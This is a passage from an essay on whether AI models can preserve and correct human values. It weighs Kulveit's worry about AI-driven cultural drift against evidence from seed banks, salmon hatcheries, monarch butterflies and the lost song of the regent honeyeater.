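Kulveit illustrates the lower limit in a later essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that the dead would return with finer animals and expel the British if her people first slaughtered their cattle and got rid of their grain. Disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today.

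Kulveit compares ideas that harm the people who hold them to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to infect many others. Selection limits how deadly such a virus becomes to the species it mainly lives in, but not to animals it infects only occasionally. Kulveit fears that ideas will escape their limit in the same way once AI systems can create, select and pass them on. Printing presses and cameras helped people make culture, whereas AI could replace people in every part of the process. He gives a silly early example from 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended glue.

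A community that adopts a ruinous value suffers the consequences, which gives it reason to reconsider. This gives some support to the claim that a model cannot correct values itself, since a model that recommends the same value keeps recommending it until someone retrains the model.

One reader of the essay objected that the Xhosa are doing well today, with more than nine million people. That is compatible with Kulveit's account, in which a belief can die out while the people recover. The reader's stronger objection is that most of the world's ideas already spread without help from Xhosa people, yet world culture has not evolved to destroy them. When selection stops protecting a group, the result may be indifference, so Kulveit needs a further reason to expect harm. People also still influence what AI systems are like. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes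 that humans select among AI algorithms, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes users' demands as the selective pressure under which these systems have evolved. AI-made culture therefore still depends on people, at least as customers.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when dependence on people makes AI beneficial to them. In the model, families of AI systems compete to multiply. Helping people slows a family's growth, but people can restore its members after a shared failure, such as a fault in the infrastructure they all use. If people restore helpful and selfish systems alike, the selfish ones recover too, without the slower growth. Selection favours helpfulness only when people are accurate enough in choosing helpful systems to restore and the systems cannot easily restore themselves. Below a minimum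 accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness, even in systems that have no other way to recover.

Lo and Zhao's model is about AI systems rather than ideas, but it suggests what is missing from Kulveit's account. When AI cannot recover without people, the number of people never falls to zero, which resembles the limit that the prophecy ran into. For a better outcome, people have to distinguish real help from apparent help and make the effort to reward the real help. Everyone may share the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave that effort to others. If people learn to make such judgments through practices, those practices matter even while AI still depends on its users.

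People might also fail to notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and Kulveit remarks that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. He expects that a culture that disempowered humans would also give them reasons to see this as moral progress. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls cultural loss "self-concealing" for this reason. The worry is reasonable, but as with MacIntyre's hypothesis, satisfaction surveys could not rule it out, because contentment could be a symptom of the loss. Sahoo proposes measuring other things, such as the share of popular works made by humans and how much people interact with one another rather than with AI. These measures could show whether practices are weakening without anyone having to decide whether the new values are worse.

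### Matching seeds with values

How much the evidence from conservation can say about values depends on how well the parts correspond.

Training data is like a seed sample in that its quality depends on how it was collected. *Lessons to learn for better safeguarding of genetic resources during tree pandemics* (2024) deals with ash dieback, a disease of Europe's ash trees. It warns that no one can show that a large collection captures enough genetic diversity unless the collectors know, for example, how many trees they need from each environment. Developers of value models often haven't decided what they are collecting, which is a more basic problem. Most of the 94 alignment papers reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) do not define values.

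The consequences of acting on a value are like selection in the field. Drought and disease kill some plants, and the survivors provide the next year's seed. Similarly, people who live under a bad rule suffer from it, complain and sometimes change it, as they did with fault-based divorce. Seeds in a freezer undergo no such selection, while a model undergoes some because raters and users reject some of its answers. But they judge whether an answer seems good, usually long before anyone knows the results of acting on it.

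Retraining a model is like regrowing stored seed. Stored seeds slowly die, so seed banks periodically sow some and harvest a fresh supply. The new seed comes from whichever plants did well in the bank's own plot, and rare types can drop out by chance. Crop scientists have measured how far such collections diverge from what farmers grow. Retraining similarly renews a model while fitting it to whoever supplied the new data, and unusual views may disappear. Conservationists also distinguish static storage, such as a seed bank, from dynamic ex situ conservation, such as an orchard where trees keep reproducing away from their original home. A model that its developer retrains every month is closer to dynamic conservation.

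Reintroduction corresponds to relearning, which is the loosest match in the analogy. Biologists can grow plants from stored seed, but nobody can turn a model back into people who hold the values it represents, because those people would have to learn the values from the model. Animals that learn from their elders are a closer parallel than seeds, since a young songbird without an adult tutor may grow up singing the wrong song. MacIntyre's revivalists were in much the same position, because they had textbooks but no scientists to learn from.

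### Where the comparison breaks down

Values have no equivalent of survival, which tests a plant's genes by whether it leaves offspring and doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to the standard. If people's values diverge from a model's over forty years, measuring the gap won't show whether the people made moral progress or merely drifted. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress precisely, but only as better performance against an objective that someone has already fixed. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes ethical inquiry as "essentially contested", meaning that competent people disagree about its methods and standards as well as its conclusions.

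The contrast with crops is less sharp than it looks. Farmers who shaped landraces, crop varieties developed over generations of saving and replanting seed, chose for taste as well as hardiness. Values also have some partial standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that a new value improves on an old one if it repairs an error or omission. By this test, no-fault divorce was an improvement to the extent that the old rule overlooked marriages that failed without anyone's misconduct. When two values conflict, a more comprehensive one may also explain when each should come first, as respect for the listener can explain when to prefer honesty and when to prefer tact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) proposes a more personal criterion for conversations with AI, which counts a change of mind as genuine learning if the person reflects on the new view and feels that it represents their values. Kulveit's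 worry undermines this criterion, because a change in the whole culture could feel just as authentic.

Researchers could compare a model with the people it represents without ranking their values, though hard cases would remain. They could ask how far the model has diverged from those people, and whether the people can still find and fix a mistake. Biologists can similarly measure how far a stored plant population has diverged from a living one, and whether it can still cope with a new disease, without deciding which is the better plant.

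A more troublesome difference is that seeds are inert, while a language model can compare cases, identify conflicts between principles and answer objections. It may therefore extend values to situations that its sources never considered. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this to the work of judges. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge, Hercules, who decides each case by finding the principles that best justify the law as a whole, and the paper suggests that more intelligent AI could use abstract values in a similar way. The finding by Kutasov and colleagues that models learn more from good reasoning than from good conduct alone gives this some support. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) calls generative AI "mechanized" tradition and adds that human culture is pretty formulaic as well, which narrows the gap between the two.

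Judges hear from losing parties, higher courts and people who have lived with their rulings. Mill asked how anyone could know that an answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show otherwise. A model can raise objections to its own conclusions, and they may be better than most people's. But it is less likely to raise an objection that nobody has thought of because nobody has yet lived with the result. To learn of such objections, it needs reports from people who still judge these matters for themselves. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* makes the related point that the usefulness of these systems depends on human culture and will continue to do so.

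The third premise is probably false as an absolute claim. A model can do some of the correcting, and may already do it better than most people on matters of fact or consistency. It is more plausible that a model cannot do all of the correcting without people. A model that reasons is more like a captive animal than a frozen seed, since the animal also learns, but from its enclosure.

The other objection is that some practices should end. Duelling taught men courage and honour and punished those who fell short, but that was no reason to preserve it. The argument from practice is consistent with this, because its aim is to protect people's ability to correct their values, and they sometimes use that ability to end a practice. Campaigners against slavery relied on sermons, petitions and lawsuits, all of which belonged to practices of their own. Conservation has a similar case in the smallpox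 virus, which officially survives in two laboratories and which no biologist wants to return to circulation. It is likewise enough to keep a good record of duelling.

It is harder to know what to say when people lose a practice they still depend on. Charles Taylor (2007), writing in The New York Review of Books, discusses *Radical Hope*, Jonathan Lear's study of the Crow people of the western United States. A Crow warrior would plant a stick in the ground before the enemy and defend that line to the death. Courage meant deeds of this kind, which the Crow counted as coups. Once they had moved to a reservation and could no longer go to war, planting the stick no longer meant anything, so a warrior couldn't even try and fail. Their chief, Plenty Coups, said "After this nothing happened" of the time after the buffalo went away.

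In Lear's account, Plenty Coups later found a new meaning for courage. He had sought guidance in a dream, as Crow custom encouraged, and learned that the old life would end but that his people could survive by listening like the chickadee, a bird they associated with foresight. He led them into farming, urged the young to attend university and took delegations to Washington to defend their land. Lear counts it as courage to face such an uncertain future clearly. A perfect record of Crow values from 1850 would have tied courage to the battlefield, but it would also have included the chickadee, and a capable model might have connected the two. But Plenty Coups could present the change as a way of continuing Crow life, which an outsider's model probably could not have done.

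The case has limits. *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope* describes Lear as uncertain about how total the loss was. The Crow also gave up their old life under pressure from the US government, not because they had come to think it wrong. The Point's *On Preservation* still applies the story to language models. The magazine's editors fear that once machines write people's essays and love letters, nobody will be able to explain why it matters who wrote them, and that words like "merit" and "deliberation" will become as hard to understand as counting coups. Chess players did not lose their game when machines learned to play it, and essayists may not lose their practice either. If they did, they would need another practice to rebuild from. The Crow lost war and the buffalo hunt, but they could still draw on their custom of seeking guidance in dreams.

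## What stored seeds keep and what they miss

Crop scientists can test directly whether an accurate copy stays useful when conditions change. Seed banks hold samples that collectors took from farmers decades ago, and in some places the same villages, or even the same families, still grow the crop.

### How a seed bank works

A seed bank can never supply a variant that its collectors missed, so the number of plants they sample matters. To sample a rare wild clover in Washington State, Greene, Kisha and colleagues (2014), in *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature*, followed 150-metre lines across each site and took material from 150 plants per site, spaced at least five metres apart so that they would pick up fewer close relatives. Each clover plant carries two copies of a gene, so 150 plants carry 300. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies in the field, a random sample of that size will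 miss it with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a variant that makes up 0.1%, the probability is 74%.

Staff then clean, dry and freeze the seed, commonly at −18°C. They dry it because damp seed ages quickly and ice can rupture its cells. Nagel, Vogel and colleagues report in *Seed conservation in ex situ genebanks* that the world's collections contain more than 6 million samples, over 90% of them kept as seed.

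Some frozen seed dies, and banks give seed to breeders and farmers, so the staff must regrow each sample from time to time. Suppose they grow 50 plants, which carry 100 copies of each gene. A variant that makes up 1% of the copies has a 37% chance of disappearing, even if it does the plant no harm. Biologists call such random change genetic drift. Selection can also adapt the sample to the bank's plot instead of the place the seed came from.

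People also make mistakes. Dreiseitl and Zavřelová (2018), in *Identification of barley powdery mildew resistances in gene bank accessions*, argue that the most serious problem of gene banks is whether samples are pure and correctly labelled. In *Powdery Mildew Resistance Genes in Single-Plant Progenies Derived from Accessions*, Dreiseitl and Nesvadba (2021) tested the offspring of five plants from each of 172 Czech barley samples. All five showed the same pattern of disease resistance in only 94 samples. Dreiseitl and Nesvadba blame such variation on stray seed and pollen during regrowing.

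The damage varies widely between collections. Greene and colleagues describe two studies of beans in which banked seed had become less diverse than the beans on farms, apparently because of how the banks regrew it. Banked Hopi maize from Arizona also differed from what Hopi farmers were still planting, and the researchers suspected both a poor original sample and the bank's practice of regrowing the seed in Iowa. But a study of Jala, a Mexican maize, found similar diversity in the bank and on farms, which the researchers credited to good sampling and careful regrowing. In the clover, Greene and colleagues found no overall difference in diversity between stored seed and the plants growing at the sites in 2009, although diversity had fallen in one of the four populations. Differences between sites were three times as strong as differences between years, and Greene and colleagues suggest that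 collectors could wait more than 15 years before sampling the same place again.

### Millet and drought

A bank can avoid all these losses and still hold seed that no longer suits the place it came from. The clearest evidence comes from Niger, where pearl millet supplies most of the calories people eat. *Selection for Earlier Flowering Crop Associated with Climatic Variations in the Sahel* (Vigouroux, Mariac and colleagues, 2011) compared millet seed collected across the country in 1976 with seed from the same 79 villages in 2003. The climate had become much drier since the middle of the century, and the rainfall zones had moved 100 to 150 kilometres south. The older seed had been stored at 4°C for 27 years without being regrown, yet 87% of it germinated, against 90% of the new seed.

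The researchers planted both collections at one field station in Niger in three different years. Because the plants shared soil and weather, lasting differences between the collections had to come from the seed. Farmers were still growing mostly the same varieties, so the team could match 136 of the 1976 samples with the same variety from the same village. On average, plants from the 2003 seed flowered 1.2 days earlier and were 6.6 centimetres shorter, with spikes 4.5 centimetres shorter. One variant of a gene called PHYC, which is associated with early flowering, had risen from 9.9% to 18.3% of copies. Chance and sampling error were unlikely to produce a rise that large. Overall genetic diversity was almost identical in the two collections.

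To check whether storage had affected the old seed, Vigouroux and colleagues grew both collections for a generation in the same field and compared the offspring. Those from the 2003 seed still flowered 1.4 days earlier. Wild-looking "weedy" millet also flowers early, but it was less common in the 2003 seed, so an increase in weeds did not cause the difference. The most likely explanation is that drought had favoured plants that finished growing before the rains stopped, and that farmers replanted seed from those plants.

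The millet's shift of about a day, if it continued at the same pace, would keep up with most of the predicted change in the rainy season. Vigouroux and colleagues cite a forecast that the season will be seven days shorter by the end of this century, or 1.9 days every 27 years. They didn't test whether the newer seed yields more grain in a drought, and they watered the plots when necessary. The early variant of PHYC also comes with shorter spikes, which probably reduces the harvest when rain is plentiful.

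Rainfall in West Africa began to recover, and from the 2000s farmers kept or brought back late-flowering millets, as *Genomic footprints of selection in early-and late-flowering pearl millet landraces* reports. A bank that had replaced its 1976 seed with the better-adapted 2003 seed would have lost plants that might soon have been useful again.

### Wheat without farmers

Niger's farmers choose the spikes they replant, so the millet study can't fully separate their influence from the weather's. In a French experiment, staff replanted wheat each year without deliberately selecting any. The national agricultural research institute crossed many lines in 1984 to make three very mixed populations, which it distributed to 12 research stations and agricultural schools. Each year's plots held 5,000 to 10,000 plants grown from the previous harvest. *Dynamic management of crop diversity* (Enjalbert,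 Dawson and colleagues, 2011) reviews what happened over 26 years.

By the tenth generation, the southern populations flowered about two and a half days earlier than the northern ones, probably because late plants in the south had to fill their grain during the summer drought. Wheat that had evolved in Toulouse produced heavier grain there than wheat from two other sites. Resistance to powdery mildew, a fungal disease, was highest in populations from the north and west, where the disease is common, and lowest where it is rare. A frozen sample of the original mixture would have contained most of the genes behind these changes, but nobody could have learned from it which combinations worked in Toulouse.

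Some of the change made the crop worse for people. The wheat grew 10 centimetres taller in four generations and 20 centimetres taller in eight, because tall plants outcompete their neighbours by shading them. At one site, the frequency of a gene variant that keeps wheat short fell from 34% to 1% in 17 generations. Breeders had introduced the short variants because tall wheat tends to fall over before harvest. Enjalbert and colleagues conclude that farmers have to select for some traits themselves. Harmful customs can likewise spread among people.

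The experiment was also hard to sustain. It grew to 19 sites by 1996, but only three remained by 2010 because political support was weak and the work was demanding. Enjalbert and colleagues doubt that the programme can still maintain the wheat's diversity, because so few sites are left and all of them are well-tended research stations. Neglect can ruin a seed bank too, but frozen samples don't need to be sown every autumn.

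### Fifty years of maize

Mexican maize shows that stored and living crops need not drift as far apart as the millet and wheat did. In the winter of 1966–67, a researcher collected 93 samples of traditional maize from 66 families in the state of Morelos and recorded the families' names. Fifty years later, McLean-Rodríguez, Costich and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces compared across 50 years*, used those records to trace the donors. They obtained 13 new samples, ten of which descended from the same seed the family had donated. The other three came from families that had kept the landrace but replaced its seed at some point. The team compared ten seedlings from each new sample with ten from its banked counterpart, at 74,739 variable positions in the DNA.

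The two groups were genetically nearly the same. Banked plants varied at 82.7% of the positions and field plants at 79.6%. In both groups, the average plant carried two different variants at 5.6% of positions. Whether a plant came from the bank or a farm explained 0.7% of the genetic variation. Most of the variants found in only one group were rare, and with ten seedlings per sample, some may have been present in the other group but missed. The bank had regrown each sample only once or twice in the half-century, which probably helped keep the groups similar.

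Eight positions in the DNA had changed more than the rest and showed signs of selection under two statistical methods. Most of them lie near regions that other researchers have linked to ear size, kernel size or yield. The match is plausible because farmers told the team that they choose next year's seed by looking at the ears in the harvest pile. For the variety called Ancho, they want wide white kernels, which make good *pozole*, a hominy soup, and sell for more. But the study compared DNA without growing the maize to harvest, so it can't show that the farmers' seed had become better for pozole or any other use.

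More alarmingly, only 12 of the original 66 families were still growing traditional maize in 2017, and the genetic comparison could cover only those who had continued. The original seed of the 13 samples contained about 83% of the variants in the whole 1967 collection, so a large share of the diversity may survive on a handful of farms. It could vanish if those households stop growing traditional maize. A farming community can lose an entire population when one family buys hybrid seed, whereas a seed bank tends to lose rare variants a few at a time.

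### Disease resistance in Moroccan barley

Disease should be the hardest test for stored seed, because pathogens keep evolving while the seed is in storage. Biologists expect any living population to trail somewhat behind changing conditions. They call this gap lag, and frozen seed cannot reduce it. Jensen (2013), in *Ongoing domestication*, examined whether the lag had left banked barley more vulnerable to powdery mildew.

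In 1985, collectors gathered a traditional barley called Beldi from five places in northern Morocco. The seed went to a seed bank in Aleppo, Syria, run by ICARDA, an international centre for farming research in dry regions. Jensen and her colleagues collected Beldi from the same places in 2008. They grew both sets for a generation in a greenhouse to remove the effects of storage, and excluded about a quarter of the new samples because genetic markers suggested that farmers had brought in different seed. They then exposed leaves of the old and new barley from each place to eight local strains of mildew, which gave 40 comparisons.

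Thirty-five of the 40 tests found no significant difference. Stored barley was more resistant in four of the others and farm barley in one. Chance would produce about two differences in 40 tests at the usual threshold, so this is weak evidence that storage is better, but it gives no support to the idea that 23 years away from the disease left the barley defenceless. A field trial near Rabat, where many strains attacked the plants at once, also gave mixed results, though the most resistant barley there came from farms.

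One gene helps to explain how old seed could do better than newer seed. Jensen found a resistance gene called Ml(Ru2) in the 1985 seed but not in the 2008 seed. Meanwhile, the share of Moroccan mildew samples that could overcome this gene fell from 50% in 1992 to 22% in 2009. The ability to overcome a resistance gene can have drawbacks for a fungus, so strains without it may do better once barley plants no longer carry the gene. The gene would then have become more useful while the seed was stored in Aleppo. Surveys in two years can't prove this sequence of events, and the gene may still exist in Moroccan fields at a low frequency. (If 5% of plants carried it, a random sample of 42, the number tested from each year, would miss it about 12% of the time.) A few of the 2008 plants also carried a different resistance gene that was absent from the 1985 seed, but about 95% of the mildew could already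 overcome it.

Greene and colleagues cite the barley as evidence that a frozen sample's inability to change, which critics usually count as its main fault, can be an advantage. Old resistance is valuable when a disease is no longer adapted to it, much as late-flowering millet is valuable when the rains return. Both benefits depend on conditions moving back towards those at the time of collection. If conditions keep moving in one direction, as they might in a steadily warming climate, old seed is less likely to suit them.

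### Rebuilding from banked seed

ICARDA lost access to its Aleppo seed bank during the Syrian civil war, but it had already sent duplicates of much of the collection to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a backup store in a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. It began withdrawing them in 2015, grew the seed in Morocco and Lebanon to rebuild working collections there, and sent fresh duplicates back to Svalbard. Without the frozen copies, ICARDA would have had to search for the same crops again in places where many farmers had stopped growing them, and some of those places were in a war zone.

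ICARDA succeeded in recovering a collection, but getting a crop back into use on farms is a further step. The French bread wheat Rouge de Bordeaux shows what can be missing when farmers take that step. The wheat dates from before modern seed laws required uniform varieties, and organic farmers have revived it. Some of their seed had passed from farmer to farmer. The rest came from a sample that a breeding company gave to the national seed bank around the 1980s. The bank sent seed from this sample to farmers on request, mostly in the 1990s. *On-farm dynamic management of genetic diversity* (Thomas, Demeulenaere and colleagues, 2012) combined the history of these exchanges with genetic tests on 19 populations of the wheat.

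Enjalbert and colleagues report genetic diversity as an index that runs from zero, when all the gene copies in a population are the same, towards one. Populations that farmers had handed down scored about 0.3, and those descended from the bank's seed scored about 0.03. The two groups also carried different variants. The bank had kept the wheat available to farmers who had no neighbour to ask, but its seed was much less diverse. The original sample may explain this more than the storage does, since a company that valued uniformity might have sent only a few similar plants. Farmers may also have added diversity over the years through mixing and accidental crosses. Either way, someone who knew Rouge de Bordeaux only from the bank would have thought it much more uniform than it was.

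### How strong the evidence is

Supporters of on-farm conservation have often claimed more than the evidence supported. Their main rationale is that crops in the field will keep evolving and so produce or preserve variants that agriculture will need. Bellon, Dulloo and colleagues (2017) favour on-farm conservation, but they concede in *In situ conservation* that the evidence for this rationale "remains fragmented" and that nobody had examined it systematically. They found good examples of existing variants becoming more common, including the Niger millet, but knew of no study that had clearly shown a new variant for disease resistance arising in a crop or its wild relatives. They also note that conservation projects had tried 59 kinds of support for farmers, with little evidence that most achieved more than farmers were already achieving for their own reasons.

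Comparisons of old and new seed also have weaknesses. A collector who returns after 25 years may sample a neighbouring population by mistake, and the stored seed may have changed in the meantime. Bellon and colleagues criticise such studies in general on both grounds, and cite the Moroccan barley as an example of the first. Jensen's genetic checks reduced this risk but excluded farms where new seed had arrived, even though exchanging seed is a normal part of how farmers keep a crop going.

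Later work has not settled the matter. A 2021 summary of earlier comparisons by McLean-Rodríguez and colleagues listed some in which farmers had lost diversity and others in which farmers had conserved it. Several found more diversity on farms than in banks, and others found that regrowing had damaged the banked seed. *Short-Term Local Adaptation of Historical Common Bean (Phaseolus vulgaris L.) Varieties* argues that even the word "conservation" can mislead when applied to fields and gardens, because bean populations change from grower to grower and season to season. Freezing seed is therefore the better way to keep a particular old bean exactly as it was.

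Bellon and colleagues still think the case for living crops is strong, partly because farmers grow so many plants. They estimate that Mexican smallholders grow about 141 billion maize plants a year on rain-fed land, so even a very rare useful mutation has many chances to occur and spread. No seed bank could sow that many. But this depends on a great many households continuing to save seed, and many now have good reasons to stop, such as higher-yielding varieties or better-paid work in town. In *Joining Hands for Conservation* (2016), the Crop Trust, which funds seed banks, argues for conserving crops both in fields and in seed banks. It says that farmers are entitled to switch to a modern variety, and that a frozen sample lets them change their minds later.

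Seed banks preserve much of what collectors sampled, provided that the collectors sampled well and the bank rarely has to regrow the seed. They occasionally preserve something the fields have lost, so the claim that they fail is too broad. But storage reliably stops adaptation. For value models, the comparison is mainly relevant to fidelity to present values, because a model can still match the values it recorded after the people it learned from have changed theirs. It isn't evidence about fidelity to future deliberation, since crops don't change by exchanging reasons.

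## What captive animals lose and what restores it

A frozen seed changes little, but captive animals keep adapting to the hatchery or zoo and learning from whatever company they have there. Captivity can change what animals inherit, because those that do best in it leave the most young. It can also interrupt teaching, so that young animals with good genes never learn something their grandparents knew. Breeders need to tell these losses apart, because teaching cannot bring back a lost gene, nor can choosing the right parents teach a bird to sing.

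### Fish that suit the hatchery

Salmon hatcheries release more than 5 billion young fish into the North Pacific each year. Staff take adults from a river, fertilise their eggs, feed the young for up to a year and let them go. The fish grow at sea and return to the river to breed, often alongside wild fish. Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014), in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*, reviewed studies of how well hatchery fish breed there. Researchers sample tissue from most of the returning adults, often at a dam, and use genetic tests to match the next generation to its parents. They divide the average number of offspring per hatchery fish by the average per wild fish. A result of 0.9 means hatchery fish leave nine offspring for every ten that wild fish leave.

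The average across 51 estimates from six studies was about 0.5. These hatcheries bred from local fish, many of them wild, and managers expected this to limit the damage.

A year of hatchery life might make any fish a worse breeder, so a low score does not prove that anything inherited has changed. Hitoshi Araki and colleagues (2007) separated the two explanations by studying steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea, in Oregon's Hood River. For five years, the hatchery there bred some steelhead from two wild parents and others from one wild parent and one hatchery parent, and raised them together. When they returned to the river to spawn, the fish with a hatchery parent produced 55–60% as many offspring as the others. A later study found that among steelhead born in the river, which had never been in a hatchery, those with two hatchery parents had 37% of the breeding success of those with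 two wild parents.

In captivity, the hatchery fish produced almost twice as many returning offspring as the wild fish bred there. The wild fish that bred best in captivity had offspring that did worst in the river. A manager who looked only at the hatchery's output would have thought the stock was improving, and a developer who judged a model only by its raters' approval might make the same mistake.

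Fast growth may explain part of the trade-off. Hatcheries give steelhead plenty of rich food and release them all at one year old, whereas wild steelhead usually take two years to leave the river. Larger fish are more likely to survive at sea, so the hatchery favours traits that speed up growth. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* reports that the young of hatchery fish outgrew the young of wild fish in the hatchery, but fewer of them survived in wild conditions. If fast growth itself reduced survival, the fastest-growing families should also have survived worst. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant.

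In *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for the change in gene activity. They crossed hatchery and wild-born steelhead from another Oregon river, the Siletz, in every combination, raised all the young in the same conditions and tested 120 of them. The hatchery parents were the offspring of wild-born fish and had spent only their first year in captivity. The team found that 385 genes differed in activity between the young of two hatchery parents and the young of two wild-born parents. Many of these genes are involved in growth, metabolism, immunity or behaviour. Among young with one parent of each kind, only five genes differed in activity depending on whether the hatchery parent was the mother or the father.

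When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, they got 385 or more differences in just under 5% of trials, so the exact number deserves some caution. But they had seen a similar pattern in the Hood River. Selection may not be the only cause, because chemical marks that switch genes on or off can also pass from parent to offspring.

Hatcheries do not always have this effect. In the Umpqua and Wenatchee rivers, fish with more hatchery ancestry bred no worse than fish with less, so hatchery fish may breed poorly mostly because of how they were raised. In the Wenatchee, for example, they tended to spawn downstream, where fish generally had fewer offspring. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* found that wild Chinook salmon in an Idaho creek had no fewer offspring when they mated with hatchery fish than when they mated with each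 other.

However, that study's main figures left out parents with no returning offspring. With those parents included, Christie and colleagues calculate that hatchery fish had about 63% of the success of wild fish. They also warn that small studies can miss real harm. In their simulations, even a sample of 400 fish gave little chance of detecting a 10% loss.

### Butterflies in a simulator

It can be hard to tell whether an animal has lost an ability or the test is misleading. Each autumn, monarch butterflies from eastern North America fly up to 4,000 kilometres to Mexico. In 2019, Ayşe Tenger-Trolander and colleagues reported that commercially bred monarchs did not head south when tethered in a flight simulator. According to a University of Chicago account, the commercial butterflies were genetically distinct from wild ones, and Marcus Kronforst, who worked on the study, believes this explains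 the loss. But monarchs of wild stock raised indoors also failed the test.

In *Captive-reared migratory monarch butterflies show natural orientation when released in the wild*, Wilcox, Newman and colleagues (2021) describe raising the young of wild-caught monarchs indoors and testing which way they flew. In a simulator, 10 of 39 headed roughly south, about as many as chance would produce, since the directions that counted as south cover a quarter of the compass. The team fitted 84 others with radio transmitters and released them. Receivers reliably tracked 29, and 28 of these flew south or southeast. The team suggests that the butterflies needed natural light from the sky to set their internal compass.

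Davis (2021) disputes this conclusion in *Captive-reared migratory monarchs fly in the wrong direction*. One reason for caution is that the weather may have pushed many of the butterflies the same way, since Wilcox and colleagues released each year's butterflies on a single day and checked the effect of wind speed but not wind direction. If they are right, a generation indoors does little lasting harm to monarchs of wild stock. Their result doesn't show whether commercial stock would recover as easily.

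### A song without teachers

The regent honeyeater, a songbird of south-eastern Australia, has lost part of its song, which males learn rather than inherit. Honeyeaters once travelled in flocks of hundreds, but people cleared much of their woodland, and fewer than 250 may remain in the wild. Only males sing the full song. A young male can't learn it from his father, who stays silent while raising chicks and then chases them away. He has to find other adult males and copy them during his first year, after which his song hardly changes.

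Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, classified the songs of 146 wild male regent honeyeaters. About 27% did not sing the usual song of their region. Some of these sang a shortened version, while 18 males (12% of the total) sang only like other species, such as friarbirds and wattlebirds. Those 18 had fewer regent honeyeaters nearby than other males did, and at least four were more than 100 kilometres from the nearest known male. They had probably learned from whatever birds they could hear.

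Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate, with odds estimated by the study's statistical model at about a tenth of those for conventional singers. But Crates and colleagues caution that the song may not be the cause, because isolated males also meet fewer females. Among males that did nest, the type of song had no detectable effect on whether they raised young. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reports that the disadvantage of the shortened song has also faded as more males sing it, and suggests that females may have grown to accept it.

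Honeyeaters bred in zoos sang a different song from wild ones. Keepers founded the zoo population in 1995 with nestlings that had not yet learned to sing, then housed each year's young males together, away from adults. The young males apparently copied one another, much as a language model may train on its own output, and as adults they sang something like the babble of wild juveniles. Zoos released 285 of these honeyeaters between 2001 and 2020, but most zoo-bred birds failed to establish a territory or pair with a wild mate.

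Zoo-bred females preferred the zoo song to the wild one, so anyone who judged the song by whether the birds liked it would have found nothing wrong. Sahoo's "self-concealing" cultural loss would look the same to those who had undergone it.

### Recordings and live tutors

In *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026) tried to teach zoo birds the wild song. They chose the version that was then the most common in the Blue Mountains, near Sydney, where they planned to release the birds. They had recordings of it and two adult males that sang it, both brought to the zoo from the wild in 2019. Over three breeding seasons, they moved 66 young males into test aviaries when the birds were about 30 days old.

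In the first season, nine young males had no tutoring. Another nine heard recordings of 25 wild males through loudspeakers from sunrise to sunset, with a song about every 25 seconds at the busiest times of day. Thirteen more shared an aviary with one wild-born adult. None of the 31 learned the song. The adult had arrived after the oldest birds had gone two and a half months without a tutor. The crowd of juveniles overwhelmed him, and they often practised with each other instead.

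The researchers used smaller groups in the second season. Two groups, of four and five males, heard only recordings, which now played twice as often. Again, none learned the song. Two other groups, of four young males each, had a wild-born adult as well as the recordings, and all eight young males learned it.

Four of the eight became tutors in the third season. They and the two wild-born males taught small groups, mainly without recordings, and another 19 young males learned the song. By the end, 32 males sang it, or 42% of the males in the zoo population.

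The team judged each bird's success by measuring nine features of its song and calculating how far the song was from the wild average, allowing for the normal variation in each feature. On this measure, the songs of the successful groups were statistically indistinguishable from wild ones. Birds that had only a live tutor copied that tutor especially closely.

Appleby and colleagues think that the young birds needed to interact with an adult. In the small groups, the adult could control the feeders, and the team saw the head-bobbing and bill-snapping that go with the climax of the song. A loudspeaker can't control feeders or make these movements. But the researchers had to fit the experiment around the zoo's breeding programme and changed the treatments each year, so other explanations remain possible. They never gave a large group a tutor from the start, so they could not tell whether the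 crowding or the delay did more harm.

All the groups that heard only recordings lived in Dubbo, while most of those with live tutors lived at the zoo's other site, in Sydney. Location probably isn't the whole explanation, because one of the small groups in the successful live-tutor treatment was in Dubbo. The paper's bird counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the listed group sizes add up to 71 instead of 66. More importantly, the team measured songs and not breeding, so it is still unclear whether the tutored males will attract wild females more easily.

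Some other species need live tutors less. Crates and colleagues cite experiments in which wild savannah sparrows learned songs from loudspeakers. They also describe captive zebra finches that began without adult tutors and developed a normal wild song within four generations, perhaps guided by inherited preferences about what to copy. The zoo honeyeaters did not develop a normal wild song in 25 years, although the untutored males in the honeyeater experiment already sounded more like wild birds than earlier zoo males had.

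### Which song to keep

By 2021, while the zoo birds were learning the full song, observers no longer detected it in the wild, where the shortened version, with half as many syllables, had replaced it. The zoo and recordings are now the only sources of the full song.

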